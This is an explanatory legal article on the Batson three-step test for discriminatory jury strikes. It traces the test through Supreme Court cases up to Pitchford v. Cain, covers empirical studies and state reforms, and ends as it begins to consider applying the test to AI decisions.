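# Could the Batson test for biased jury strikes be used to challenge discriminatory AI decisions?

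## What does Batson v. Kentucky require?

In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the leading American decision on racial discrimination in jury selection, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a prosecutor may not remove people from a jury because of their race. The Court also set out a three-step procedure for finding out whether a prosecutor has done so. First, the defendant points to facts that make a removal look suspicious. Next, the prosecutor has to give a reason other than race. Finally, the judge decides whether race was the real reason, which has to be inferred from what the prosecutor did and said. Someone whom an AI system has turned down for a job or a loan faces a similar problem, and legal writers have proposed a version of the procedure for such people. Whether it would help them depends on who has to prove what at each step, and how strongly.

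### Strikes without reasons

An American trial court picks its jury from a larger group of summoned citizens, called the venire. The judge or the lawyers question them during voir dire, and either side may ask the judge to dismiss anyone who shows a specific and provable bias. Each side also has a fixed number of peremptory challenges, or strikes, which it can use to remove prospective jurors without giving a reason. In the burglary trial that led to *Batson*, the prosecutor had six strikes and the defence had nine.

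English common law gave a defendant in a felony trial 35 peremptory challenges, and in 1790 Congress gave the same number to defendants in treason trials. By 1870 most American states, if not all, had also given prosecutors a substantial number. The U.S. Supreme Court reviewed this history approvingly in *Swain v. Alabama* (1965). Justice Byron White wrote for the majority that lawyers strike jurors on sudden impressions, on looks and gestures, and often on race, religion, nationality or occupation. He did not regard this as a defect, since a lawyer choosing among strangers knows little about them and need not believe that a given juror is biased, only that someone from another group is less likely to be. White thought the system gave both sides a jury they could trust and let lawyers question jurors closely without worrying that an offended juror would stay on to decide the case.

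Such a system gives a judge little basis for telling a strike motivated by racial prejudice from one made on a hunch. Under *Swain*, the judge was not supposed to ask which it was.

### Why the Court abandoned *Swain*

An Alabama court had convicted Robert Swain, a Black man, of rape and sentenced him to death. Of the eight Black men on the venire, two were exempt from service and the prosecutor struck the other six. No Black person had served on a trial jury in Talladega County since about 1950, although Black men made up 26 per cent of the county's men over 21 and an average of six or seven were on the venire in each criminal case.

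The Court upheld the conviction. It agreed that a state may not deliberately keep Black citizens off juries. In any single trial, however, judges had to presume that the prosecutor was using strikes to obtain a fair jury, even if the defendant alleged that the prosecutor had removed every Black juror because of race. Otherwise, Justice White reasoned, judges would be reviewing every strike for "reasonableness and sincerity", and the challenge would no longer be peremptory. He allowed that a defendant might succeed by proving that a prosecutor removed Black jurors in case after case, whatever the crime and whoever the defendant, so that none ever served. Swain had shown that Black jurors were absent from the county's juries, but not how far prosecutors were responsible for this outside his own trial. Under Alabama's rules the defence made two strikes for every one by the prosecution, so the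 absence of Black jurors did not by itself prove that prosecutors had removed them.

Few defendants could meet the burden of proof that applied before *Batson*. A federal appeals court explained that a defendant would need to find out, for a number of past trials, the race of the people tried, the racial makeup of each jury pool and jury, and how both sides had used their strikes. Many courts did not record jurors' race or transcribe their questioning, and the Court acknowledged in *Batson* that the burden was impossible to meet in those courts. Justice Lewis Powell called it "a crippling burden of proof" that had left prosecutors' strikes largely immune from review.

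James Batson, a Black man, stood trial in Kentucky for burglary and receiving stolen goods. The prosecutor struck all four Black potential jurors, which left an all-white jury. Batson's lawyer objected, but the judge said the parties could "strike anybody they want to". The jury convicted Batson on both counts.

The Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two. Writing for the majority, Powell drew on earlier cases about how officials compile the jury pool. In those cases, the Court had allowed defendants to raise an inference of discrimination from the facts of their own case, because a single discriminatory act by an official is unlawful whether or not the official repeats it. Requiring a pattern would mean that several people had to suffer discrimination before any of them could object. Powell applied the same reasoning to strikes. He added that discriminatory strikes also wrong the excluded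 jurors and damage public confidence in the courts.

After *Batson*, a defendant no longer needed data about other trials. Evidence from jury selection in the defendant's own case could be enough. The Court later extended the rule to strikes by defence lawyers, strikes by private parties in civil suits, strikes based on sex, and objections by parties who do not share the struck juror's race.

### Purpose, effect and pretext

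Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex, as when an employer throws away applications from Black candidates. American lawyers also call it intentional discrimination, and European lawyers call it direct discrimination. Disparate impact, which European lawyers call indirect discrimination, means that a neutral rule hurts one group more than another without sufficient justification. For example, an employer may be liable for disparate impact if it requires a diploma for work that does not need one, in a town where Black adults are less likely to have one, even if it never considered race.

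*Batson* covers only disparate treatment. It applies the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, and the Court has held since *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a violation of that clause requires a discriminatory purpose. Unequal results are evidence of purpose but are not themselves a violation. As Powell noted, an exclusion can be so lopsided that it is very hard to explain on any ground but race. In *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), a prosecutor struck two Spanish-speaking Latino jurors because he feared that they would not accept the official English translation of testimony given in Spanish. That reason will remove Latino jurors far more often than others, but the Court still treated it as neutral and rejected the claim.

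People rarely admit to a discriminatory purpose, so most disputes are about pretext, meaning a stated reason that was not the real one. If the prosecutor's explanation turns out to be false, the judge may infer that the prosecutor was hiding a racial motive. Courts were already using this order of proof in employment cases under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Powell cited those cases when he set out the *Batson* procedure.

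The *Batson* test separates the burden of production from the burden of persuasion. The burden of production is the duty to offer evidence or a reason, whether or not it persuades. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the judge. The objector must first produce some evidence, and the burden of production then passes to the prosecutor. The burden of persuasion stays with the objector throughout, so if the judge is still undecided after hearing everything, the strike stands.

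### Step one: the objector raises an inference

The objector must first make a prima facie case, which means presenting enough evidence to raise an inference of discrimination and require the other side to respond. In Powell's original version, the defendant had to show that he belonged to a recognised racial group and that the prosecutor had struck members of it. He could assume that strikes allow "those to discriminate who are of a mind to discriminate". He then had to show that these facts and any other relevant circumstances supported an inference that the prosecutor had struck the jurors because of their race. Powell gave two examples of relevant circumstances: a pattern of strikes against Black jurors, and revealing questions or remarks by the prosecutor.

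California's courts required considerable evidence of bias before making a prosecutor explain his strikes. Jay Shawn Johnson, a Black man, was on trial there over the death of his white girlfriend's 19-month-old child. After dismissals for cause, 43 eligible jurors remained, three of them Black, and the prosecutor used three of his 12 strikes to remove all three. (Twelve random strikes would do so about once in 56 attempts.) The trial judge warned the prosecutor that "we are very close" but did not ask him to explain. She read the jurors' questionnaires herself, found answers that might have justified the strikes, and ruled that Johnson had not shown a "strong likelihood" of group bias. The state's highest court upheld her ruling. It read *Batson* as requiring an objector to show at the outset that the strikes, if unexplained, were more likely than not based on race.

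The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that standard by eight votes to one in *Johnson v. California* (2005). An objector gets past step one with evidence that would permit a judge to infer discrimination, even if the judge is not yet persuaded that discrimination is more likely than not. Justice John Paul Stevens explained that the threshold has to be low because the objector has not yet heard the prosecutor's explanation and cannot know for certain some of the facts that matter. The judge should make that judgment only after all the evidence and arguments are in. Justice Joyce Kennard, one of the dissenters in the California court, had similarly objected that a trial judge should not speculate about a prosecutor's reasons when nobody has established what they were.

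California reasonably objected that, with so low a bar, a defendant would win on a bare inference of discrimination whenever a prosecutor refused to answer. Stevens replied that the judge would still go on to step three with the original evidence, and could count the refusal to explain as further support for the inference.

### Step two: the prosecutor gives a reason

The prosecutor must now give a neutral reason, meaning one that does not on its face refer to race. Powell wrote that the prosecutor cannot merely deny a racial motive or vouch for his own good faith, and cannot say that he expected Black jurors to favour a Black defendant. The reason can fall well short of what a dismissal for cause would require, but it must be reasonably specific and, in Powell's words, "related to the particular case to be tried".

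Nine years later the Court greatly reduced the force of those words. A prosecutor at a Missouri robbery trial had struck two Black men from the jury panel. He said that both had moustaches and goatee beards that looked "suspicious to me", and that the first man also had the longest hair of anybody on the panel, curly and unkempt. He added that the second man had once been threatened with a sawn-off shotgun in a supermarket robbery and might think that a robbery requires a gun, when this one had involved none. A federal appeals court accepted the strike of the second man but not the first, because the prosecutor had offered no plausible reason to think that hair affects how someone does a juror's job.

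In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the appeals court in an unsigned opinion, holding that the reason given at step two need not be persuasive, "or even plausible". The prosecutor had met his burden because long hair and beards are not peculiar to any race. The appeals court was wrong to ask whether his explanation was reasonable. The only issue was whether it was genuine, which is decided at step three. The justices argued that rejecting a silly reason at step two would in effect put the burden of persuasion on the prosecutor.

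Stevens dissented, joined by Justice Stephen Breyer, and accused the majority of overruling part of *Batson* without a hearing. He asked why it should be enough for a prosecutor to say that a juror's surname began with S when it is not enough to say "I had a hunch". He quoted an earlier warning from the Missouri Supreme Court that prosecutors who wanted to could easily learn stock neutral explanations, which would make *Batson* a "charade".

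The majority's reasoning about burdens is hard to fault. A duty to give a reason differs from a duty to give a good one, and the majority did say that judges "may (and probably will)" later find fantastic reasons to be pretexts. But Stevens was right that after *Purkett* almost any prosecutor who gives a reason other than race will get through step two. Any protection the procedure gives therefore has to come from the judge at step three.

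### Step three: the judge decides whether to believe it

The judge then decides whether the objector has proved purposeful discrimination, and may consider any relevant evidence. Sometimes there is written evidence of intent, such as the prosecution's notes in *Foster v. Chatman* (2016). Far more often, the objector relies on comparative analysis, which examines whether the prosecutor applied a stated reason to similar people of another race. For example, a prosecutor who says he struck a Black juror for having a relative in prison, but kept a white juror who also had one, would need to explain the difference. In *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court called such comparisons a potentially important step in deciding a *Batson* claim.

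*Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005) established the method's authority. Texas prosecutors trying Thomas Miller-El for capital murder had struck 10 qualified Black members of the jury pool, 91 per cent of those eligible. In an earlier ruling in the same case, quoted by The Black Commentator (2005), the Court had observed that "happenstance is unlikely to produce this disparity". In 2005 Justice David Souter also compared struck Black jurors with white jurors whom the prosecutors had accepted. One of the Black jurors, Billy Jean Fields, had said that he could vote for a death sentence. The prosecutor misstated his testimony, claiming that Fields would not do so if the defendant might be rehabilitated, but raised no such worry about white jurors who had expressed more doubt than Fields. When defence counsel pointed out the mistake, the prosecutor came up with a new reason, that Fields's brother had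 a conviction.

Souter drew two rules from such material. If a prosecutor's stated reason for a strike applies just as well to an otherwise similar juror of another race whom the prosecutor kept, that is evidence of discrimination. The strike must also be judged on the reasons the prosecutor gave at the time, and neither the prosecutor nor an appeals court can substitute a better one later. The dissenters wanted the compared jurors to match in every respect on which the prosecutor had relied. Souter rejected this because people never match exactly, so the requirement would make the comparison useless. How closely the jurors must match is still the method's weak point, because a prosecutor who gives three reasons for a strike can nearly always find one that did not apply to the white juror.

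Three years later the Court overturned a conviction because of a single strike. The jury pool for Allen Snyder's murder trial in Louisiana had 85 people, nine of them Black. According to SCOTUSblog's *Court finds flaws in La. jury choice*, the prosecution removed all nine, four for stated causes and five with peremptory strikes. One of the five was Jeffrey Brooks, a college senior. The prosecutor gave two reasons for striking him: Brooks had looked very nervous, and he was worried about missing his student teaching, so he might favour a verdict on a lesser charge to get home sooner.

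The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Snyder v. Louisiana* (2008), considered the two reasons separately. A trial judge can see whether a juror is nervous and an appeals court cannot, so a judge's finding that a lawyer sincerely relied on nervousness deserves deference. But the judge had allowed the strike without saying which reason he believed, and the justices would not assume that he had believed the one about nervousness. They then considered the student teaching. Brooks's dean had already told the court that the missed time would not be a problem, and the trial was expected to be short. The prosecutor had also accepted white jurors with conflicting obligations that looked at least as pressing, including a contractor who had houses to finish and whose wife was recovering from surgery. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for a majority of seven, found the student-teaching explanation unconvincing enough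 to establish a violation on its own. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, writing that nothing in the record showed that the trial judge was clearly wrong.

An appeals court can overturn the step-three ruling only if it is clearly wrong, which favours whoever won at trial. The ruling is a finding of fact about whether a lawyer was telling the truth, and the trial judge was there to observe the lawyer. *Snyder* is therefore an unusual result. It also shows how much a reviewing court can learn from a transcript if it records what the lawyers asked the other jurors and how those jurors answered.

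### A trial that stopped at step two

*Pitchford v. Cain*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on 28 May 2026, concerned a judge who never reached step three of the *Batson* test. In 2004 two Black teenagers, Terry Pitchford and Eric Bullins, robbed a grocery shop near Grenada, Mississippi, and the white owner was killed. According to the majority, Bullins fired the fatal shots. He made a plea agreement and received a 20-year sentence. The state sought the death penalty for Pitchford, who had fired a gun loaded with rat shot.

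The prosecutor struck four of the five Black people who came up during jury selection. Pitchford's lawyers objected, and the judge agreed that the numbers made out a prima facie case and asked for reasons. The prosecutor said that one juror had returned to court 15 minutes late, two had brothers with convictions for violent offences, and the fourth resembled Pitchford because he was young, unmarried and a father. The judge called each reason race neutral as the prosecutor gave it, then moved straight on to the defence's strikes. When defence counsel raised the matter again at the end of jury selection, the judge told them that their objections were "clear in the record", repeated that all the reasons were race neutral, and concluded that there had been no *Batson* violation. The jury that convicted Pitchford had eleven white members and one Black member, in a county that was then about 40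 per cent Black. The Equal Justice Initiative's *Supreme Court Rules for Man on Mississippi Death Row in Racial Bias Case* dates the verdict to 8 February 2006 and the death sentence to the next day.

The judge's conclusion does not follow from his premise. Under *Purkett*, calling a reason race neutral means only that the prosecutor has met the burden of production. The reason may still be false, and all four of these reasons could be tested by checking whether any white juror had come back late, and whether the prosecutor had kept white jurors who had relatives with convictions or who were young, single parents. In a motion for a new trial, Pitchford's lawyers alleged that the prosecutor had removed Black people with the same family, living, social or marital circumstances as white people who stayed. The judge denied the motion summarily. In 2010 the Mississippi Supreme Court held, over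 a dissent, that Pitchford had waived the argument because his lawyers had not made it during jury selection.

By then the case also involved a 1996 statute, the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, which lets a federal court set aside a state conviction only if the state court applied settled federal law unreasonably or found the facts unreasonably. A federal district judge thought the Mississippi court's ruling was unreasonable enough to set the conviction aside. An appeals court disagreed, but the Supreme Court sided with the district judge, five votes to four.

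Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, held that once the prosecutor has offered neutral reasons, defence counsel "must at least have an opportunity" to argue that they were not the actual reasons, and the judge must then decide whether they were. Neither happened at Pitchford's trial. Pitchford had not waived his argument, because the judge had cut his lawyers off and assured them that the objection was on record. Mississippi's lawyers argued that he had preserved his *Batson* objection but waived his claim that the reasons were pretextual. Kavanaugh replied that this "slices *Batson* way too thin", since a *Batson* objection at that stage is an argument about pretext. He added that defence lawyers typically compare struck jurors with similar white jurors at step three because this is often the only way to prove a violation.

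Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting with Thomas, Alito and Justice Amy Coney Barrett, described the three steps in much the same terms. He disagreed about waiver and about how far federal judges must defer to state courts. Mississippi requires a defendant to put each *Batson* argument to the trial judge, and the Supreme Court had long allowed states to make such rules. On Gorsuch's reading, counsel had asked only to "reserve" their objection and had then repeated the statistics from step one. One of the trial lawyers later stated that she had failed to challenge the reasons as pretextual. The transcript also showed that the defence team was quite willing to interrupt the judge. Gorsuch thought it at least reasonable to conclude that they had never tried to make the comparison, and the 1996 statute requires only that the state court's conclusion be reasonable.

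Gorsuch gave a fuller account of what the prosecutor had said. The prosecutor had also said that the juror who came back late had a history of mental problems, and that the young father had expressed no opinion on the death penalty. These details matter when comparing jurors, because a white juror who was late but had no such history is a less exact match. No one had yet tested the comparison. The majority held that Pitchford had not given up his chance to argue that the prosecutor had discriminated, but it did not find that the prosecutor had done so. It sent the case back to the lower courts, and Gorsuch observed that it had not said what should happen there.

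## Has the test stopped discrimination in jury selection?

The *Batson* test has not stopped discrimination in jury selection, and hardly anyone who studies American juries thinks it has. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who voted with the majority in *Batson*, predicted that discriminatory strikes would continue until courts eliminated peremptory challenges. Three decades later, Abel (2018) defended the decision in *Batson's Appellate Appeal and Trial Tribulations*, but began by conceding that nearly all the scholarly literature called it broken. People still disagree about how much discrimination the procedure prevents and whether a different one would do better. These questions matter to anyone who wants to copy the test for AI decisions, because the copy would start with the same weaknesses.

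### The six trials of Curtis Flowers

Doug Evans, a white district attorney, prosecuted Curtis Flowers, a Black man, six times for the 1996 murders of four people at a furniture store in Winona, Mississippi, where Flowers had worked briefly. The Mississippi Supreme Court overturned the first three convictions, and courts found that Evans had discriminated in striking jurors at the second and third trials. The next two juries could not agree. *Detecting Racial Bias in Jury Selection* (2021) records that the fourth jury split seven to five for conviction, with all five Black jurors voting to acquit. A prosecutor might therefore have hoped that removing Black jurors would make a conviction more likely. In 2010 a sixth jury convicted Flowers and sentenced him to death. It had eleven white members and one Black member, drawn from a jury pool that was 42 per cent Black according to the Equal Justice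 Initiative's *Supreme Court Reverses Mississippi Death Penalty Case Due to Racial Bias*.

The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that conviction in 2019 by seven votes to two. Justice Kavanaugh's opinion relied on four facts. Over the six trials, the state had struck 41 of the 42 Black prospective jurors it could have struck. At the sixth trial, it struck five of the six Black prospective jurors. The prosecution asked those five people 145 questions (29 each) and the 11 seated white jurors 12 questions (about one each). Finally, Evans had struck a Black woman, Carolyn Wright, partly because she knew several defence witnesses and had worked at the same Walmart as Flowers's father. Three white prospective jurors also had connections to people in the case but, as SCOTUSblog noted, prosecutors did not ask them the same detailed follow-up questions.

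A prosecutor who questions Black jurors closely but accepts white jurors with few questions will learn only about the Black jurors' relatives and acquaintances who could be cited as reasons for a strike. The transcript will then contain real differences between the two groups that his questioning produced, and a later comparison of jurors will make his reasons look better than they are.

Justice Thomas, dissenting, thought that most of the struck jurors knew Flowers or his family and that any prosecutor would have wanted to remove them. The Mississippi Supreme Court had already upheld the conviction twice, the second time after the U.S. Supreme Court told it to reconsider. It held that the violations at earlier trials did not undermine Evans's explanations at the sixth. Prosecutors dropped the charges in September 2020.

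Very few defendants could repeat this. *Batson* was supposed to free defendants from having to prove a pattern across many trials, yet Flowers won largely because he could show one, and only because the state had tried him six times. Kavanaugh declined to say that any one of the four facts would have been enough, and wrote that the decision broke "no new legal ground". Justice Alito, concurring, thought the case was probably "one of a kind". In *The End of Batson?*, Frampton and Osowski (2024) see the same habit in the Court's other jury cases, where every few years it condemns racism in strong terms but in an opinion so tied to extreme facts that the next defendant can hardly use it.

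### What the strikes look like in bulk

Reporters from American Public Media, whose podcast *In the Dark* covered the Flowers case, wanted to know whether his trials were typical of Evans's district. According to *Automating Transparency Mechanisms in the Judicial System Using LLMs* (2024), a team of seven spent a year assembling records of about 305 trials held between 1992 and 2017. They found that prosecutors had struck Black jurors at 4.5 times the rate for white jurors.

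Prosecutors could answer a ratio like that by saying that Black jurors in the district more often knew the defendant or had doubts about the death penalty, and were struck for those reasons. *Nonparametric Assessment of Racial Disparities in Prosecutorial Peremptory Strikes* (Guo, Kennedy and Ben-Michael, 2025) tests this explanation on the 89 trials for which transcripts of the jurors' questioning (voir dire) exist. The analysis covers 741 Black and 1,541 white jurors whom the state could have struck, and 120 recorded characteristics, including education, marital status, answers during voir dire, the charge, the judge and the prosecutor.

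Write Y = 1 if the state struck a juror, A = 1 if the juror was Black and 0 if white, and X for the 120 characteristics. The researchers estimated the average, over all these jurors, of

E[Y | A = 1, X] − E[Y | A = 0, X].

The researchers subtracted the strike rate for white jurors from the rate for Black jurors with the same recorded characteristics, then averaged the differences. Almost no two people match on all 120 characteristics, so the researchers had to fit two statistical models. One predicts the chance of a strike from a juror's race and characteristics. The other predicts the chance that a juror with given characteristics is Black, and they used it to correct the first model's errors. Statisticians call this method doubly robust because the estimate is sound if at least one of the models is right.

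The gap came out at 37 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 31 to 42. In Guo (2026), in *Batson's Blind Spot*, the same result appears as nearly seven times the odds of a strike. (Odds compare strikes with non-strikes, so this does not mean that prosecutors struck Black jurors seven times as often.)

The gap also varied considerably by type of juror. It was widest among jurors who knew the defendant, or whose relatives or friends had faced criminal accusations. Prosecutors can easily give a race-neutral reason for striking these jurors. If prosecutors cared only about the accused relative, they would strike Black and white jurors with accused relatives at about the same rate. Guo infers that prosecutors act on the reason more readily when the juror is Black. If so, the accused relative gives prosecutors a reason to offer the judge but doesn't explain the racial gap.

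Some of the pattern may be arithmetic. Prosecutors presumably strike jurors of both races more often when the juror has a tie to crime, and a gap measured in percentage points can be larger where strikes are common. Uneven questioning could also distort the figures, because if nobody asked a white juror about accused relatives, the data would not show them. Guo and colleagues calculated that unrecorded factors, such as dialect, mannerisms and missing answers, would need to change the chance of a strike substantially for about 44 per cent of the jurors before the data became compatible with no gap. That is a large share, but lawyers often cite demeanour as a reason for strikes, and transcripts leave it out.

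This is strong evidence about one Mississippi district over 25 years, but it would not have won a *Batson* objection for any defendant in those 89 trials, because a judge has to decide why a particular lawyer struck a particular juror. If a prosecutor says he struck a juror because her brother had been accused of a crime, the defendant needs a white juror whom the prosecutor kept, who also has an accused brother, and whose brother came up in questioning, and many jury pools will not include one.

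### How objections fare in court

Most *Batson* objections fail, and Abel, though sympathetic to the doctrine, describes appeals based on it as "extremely hard to win". In the California case *People v. Rhoades*, a retrial to decide whether a man should be sentenced to death, the prosecutor struck four Black women, removing every Black prospective juror. The state's highest court found that this did not support even an inference of discrimination. Justice Goodwin Liu dissented. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, he pointed out that his court had not found a violation in the strike of a Black juror for more than 30 years, and he criticised judges for thinking up reasons that prosecutors had not given.

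Defendants who do win wait a long time. Justice Breyer counted 17 years of litigation in Thomas Miller-El's case, with eight proceedings and 23 judges, only six of whom found a violation. Flowers waited 23 years from the murders to his victory in the Supreme Court. Timothy Foster waited about 30, although the prosecution's notes marked the Black jurors.

Much of this is due to *Purkett*, under which a reason need not be plausible to get past step two. Abel gives examples of reasons that have counted as neutral: one juror wore a beret one day and a sequined cap the next, another said "government" twice, and another had no outside hobbies. He thinks a cautious prosecutor will choose something that leaves no trace on the record, such as poor eye contact, which neither the trial judge nor an appeals court can easily disprove.

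Courts do reject some reasons at step two. The Colorado Lawyer's *Batson—Aging Well or In Need of Revision?* (2022) lists decisions against strikes based on dreadlocks and on gold teeth. It also describes *People v. Ojeda*, in which a Colorado prosecutor struck a Hispanic man who had experienced racial profiling, fearing that he would steer the jury towards a "race-based reason" for the charges against a Latino defendant. Colorado's highest court held that this explanation was overtly about race. In *State v. Holmes*, Connecticut's highest court accepted fear or distrust of the police as a neutral reason, but asked a task force to consider changing the law. Roughly, courts reject reasons that mention race, or something close to a synonym for it, and accept reasons that merely apply to more Black people than white people, so prosecutors can learn to give reasons of the second kind.

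Two further problems would remain even if judges were stricter about reasons. The first is that upholding an objection is socially awkward, because the trial judge appears to be declaring that a lawyer who may be in the same courtroom next week discriminated and then lied about it. The Colorado court tried to reassure judges in *Ojeda* that upholding an objection does not label anyone a racist or a liar, but the awkwardness is hard to remove while step three requires judges to decide whether the stated reason was the real one.

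The other problem is that the lawyer may be sincere. Marshall warned in 1986 that unconscious racism might lead a prosecutor to see a Black juror as "sullen" or "distant" when he would not see a white juror that way for identical behaviour, and that a judge might share the impression. Because that prosecutor gives his actual reason, a test designed to catch false explanations will pass him. It may also pass a lawyer who strikes whomever an AI tool recommends and honestly says so. *Pitchford* does not address sincere explanations. It gives defence lawyers a firmer right to argue pretext, which Our Tupelo's *Supreme Court misses chance to fix jury discrimination in Pitchford case* describes as a modest procedural gain.

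### Washington and California stop asking about purpose

Washington, the first state to rewrite the test, did so after its Supreme Court rejected a claim under it. In *State v. Saintcalle* (2013), a prosecutor had struck Anna Tolson, the only Black person in the jury pool, after questioning her far more extensively than anyone else, much of it about her views on racism in the legal system. He said he struck her because she was inattentive and a friend of hers had recently been killed. The court let the strike stand, but the majority wrote that *Batson* was not robust enough to combat discrimination and suggested that a court rule might do better. After five years of argument, much of it between civil liberties lawyers and prosecutors, the court adopted General Rule 37 in April 2018.

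Under the rule, an objector no longer has to make a prima facie case. Once someone objects, the other side must explain the strike. The judge then asks whether "an objective observer could view race or ethnicity as a factor" in it. The rule defines this observer as someone who knows that unconscious and institutional biases, as well as deliberate discrimination, have unfairly kept people off Washington juries. If such an observer could, the judge must disallow the strike and need not find that the lawyer meant to discriminate. The judge considers, among other things, whether the lawyer questioned this juror more than others, kept jurors who gave similar answers, or gave a reason disproportionately associated with a race.

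Judges in Washington must also presume that seven reasons for a strike are invalid: contact with the police; distrust of the police or a belief that they engage in racial profiling; a close relationship with someone who has been stopped, arrested or convicted; living in a high-crime neighbourhood; having a child outside marriage; receiving state benefits; and not being a native English speaker. The rule also limits reasons based on demeanour.

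California's legislature passed a similar law in 2020, now section 231.7 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure. It protects more groups, including those defined by sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, national origin and religion. The judge must find a "substantial likelihood" that an objectively reasonable person would view membership in such a group as a factor in the strike. The statute sets this threshold below more likely than not, though the wording sounds stricter than Washington's "could view". The legislators also added a juror's clothes or personal appearance and a juror's or family member's underemployment to the list of suspect reasons.

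The lists would have changed the cases that made *Batson* easy to evade. In California, the long hair and beards cited in *Purkett* would now be presumptively invalid reasons for a strike. Three of the four strikes in *Pitchford* rested at least partly on reasons on Washington's list. One of those reasons, having a relative in trouble with the law, is also one of the two characteristics for which Guo found the widest racial gap in Mississippi. Judges in these states no longer have to decide whether a prosecutor is using such a reason as cover, which a single trial seldom gives them the evidence to do.

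Critics found the lists one-sided. When Arizona considered a similar rule, its chief justice, Robert Brutinel, noted that it would have stopped prosecutors from striking people with relatives in prison but would not have stopped defence lawyers from striking people whose relatives were all police officers. The chief prosecutor of Arizona's largest county predicted that every new law review article would bring a petition to lengthen the list. A lawyer who wants to discriminate can also look for a reason that is not on the list, although it must now look innocent to an observer who has been told to be suspicious.

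It is also hard to tell from court records whether such rules work. They make objections easier to win, so a rise in successful objections would not show whether lawyers were discriminating more or less. A proper test would compare strike rates for similar jurors before and after the change, as Guo and colleagues compared them across races, and the data would be just as laborious to collect.

Connecticut and New Jersey adopted rules like Washington's in 2022. Colorado's highest court rejected a similar rule for lack of consensus after its committee had recommended it by seven votes to five. The future of California's statute is uncertain. The Daily Journal's *Saving California's jury bias reform from judicial retreat* (2026) warned in May that pending court challenges could bring back doctrines the legislature had meant to remove.

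### Arizona abolishes the strikes

Arizona's Supreme Court went further and ended peremptory challenges in all trials from 1 January 2022. Frampton and Osowski report that this became the conservative choice because many judges privately thought the Washington model "too woke", while abolition treated both sides alike and required no judge to assess anyone's unconscious bias. Figures from Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, contributed to the decision. In 2019 prosecutors there struck Black jurors 40 per cent more than their share of the jury pool, and Native American jurors 50 per cent more. Defence lawyers disproportionately struck white jurors.

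The change took effect on a single date, which makes its consequences easier to study. Halper and Kashner (2024), in *The Effect of Jury Selection on Convictions by Race*, collected criminal court records from Maricopa County and from New Mexico, which kept its strikes. They inferred from surnames which defendants were Hispanic and measured the gap in jury conviction rates between Hispanic and other defendants. They then compared how the gap changed after abolition in Maricopa County with any change in New Mexico. The gap fell by about 13 percentage points. Juries in Maricopa County had been about 8 points more likely to convict Hispanic defendants than others, and afterwards were about 6 points less likely to.

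That is a surprisingly large effect and should be treated with caution. The standard error is 5 points, so the data are compatible with a fall of roughly 3.5 to 23 points. The gap also reversed, which could mean that Hispanic defendants had been taking stronger cases to trial all along, or that something else changed in 2022. Halper and Kashner found no sign that different kinds of defendants had begun choosing jury trials. They also found no significant change in trials decided by a judge alone, where strikes are irrelevant, but there were so few of these that they could have missed a large change. Arizona had already limited strikes during the pandemic, so the "before" period includes some trials with fewer strikes, though this should if anything have made the measured effect smaller. Above all, they had no information about the jurors, so they can say that juries chosen without strikes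 treated Hispanic defendants more favourably, but not whether those juries were more diverse.

In *Complicating Racial Justice Narratives*, Harawa (2025) doubts that abolishing peremptory strikes is the victory for racial justice that many reformers consider it. He argues that prosecutors who want fewer Black jurors could still ask judges to dismiss them for cause, citing the jurors' bad experiences with the police. *The Jury Sunshine Project* provides some support for this. It found that when peremptory strikes were still available in North Carolina, trial judges there removed nonwhite jurors for cause about 30 per cent more often than white jurors. Harawa also objects that defendants, who are disproportionately people of color, would lose their only way to remove jurors whose bias they have good reason to fear but cannot prove.

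Defendants do seem to lose something when they lose their strikes. *Down to the Last Strike* (2025) compares defendants who used every strike they had with defendants who stopped one short. A defendant with a strike left has probably removed every juror worth removing, while one with none left may have to accept a juror they would have struck. Juries were significantly more likely to convict the defendants who had used every strike, which suggests that strikes affect verdicts and that lawyers have some skill in using them. But prosecutors have the same skill. If Halper and Kashner are right, Hispanic defendants in Maricopa County gained more from the loss of the prosecutor's strikes than they lost with their own. It is unknown whether that holds for Black defendants, who are a small minority there.

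### The case for keeping *Batson*

Abel defends *Batson* for what it offers defendants on appeal. A defendant who wins a *Batson* objection during jury selection may get little more than a different juror, but one who wins on appeal automatically gets a new trial, without having to show that the strike changed the verdict. By then better evidence may have surfaced, such as the prosecutors' notes, training materials or conduct in other cases, and the appeals judges do not have to work alongside the lawyer they are criticising. Abel compares the doctrine with the other legal arguments available to defendants who believe that race tainted their trials, and concludes that it is the only one they can realistically hope to win. On this view, *Batson* appeals are worthwhile even though they rarely succeed.

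*Batson* could also be a strong deterrent even if few challenges succeed. If a prosecutor decides against striking a Black juror because the strike would be hard to explain, there is no strike, objection or appeal to count. Offit (2021) looked for this effect in *Race-Conscious Jury Selection* by interviewing federal prosecutors and watching them pick juries over five years. She found that they worried a ruling that they had violated *Batson* would damage their reputations. This worry restrained them, but it also made race essential to their planning. Offit therefore favours strengthening the procedure over discarding it.

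Her evidence is credible but limited, because a prosecutor who thinks hard about how a strike will look may either keep the juror or prepare a better excuse, and both count as taking *Batson* seriously. Fear of a ruling also did little to prevent discrimination in Evans's district, where the 37-point gap arose entirely under *Batson*. Judges had ruled against Evans twice before Flowers's fourth trial began, and he still prosecuted Flowers three more times. He did not resign until 2023, under pressure that came in large part from the reporters' findings. In North Carolina, prosecutors in Greensboro, Raleigh and Fayetteville accepted a higher share of nonwhite jurors than those in Charlotte, Winston-Salem and Durham, although *Batson* applied to all of them. Deterrence through reputation probably depends on whether colleagues and local judges would think less of a lawyer who was caught, and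 on whether anyone is tracking strikes.

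## What would the three steps look like for an AI decision?

Despite its failures in jury selection, the *Batson* procedure addresses a problem that people turned down by software also face, which is that they cannot see how the decision was made. A defendant cannot read a prosecutor's mind, but he can make the prosecutor explain a strike and then test the explanation against how the prosecutor treated other jurors. An AI model whose workings are secret or too complicated to follow is no more opaque than a prosecutor's mind.

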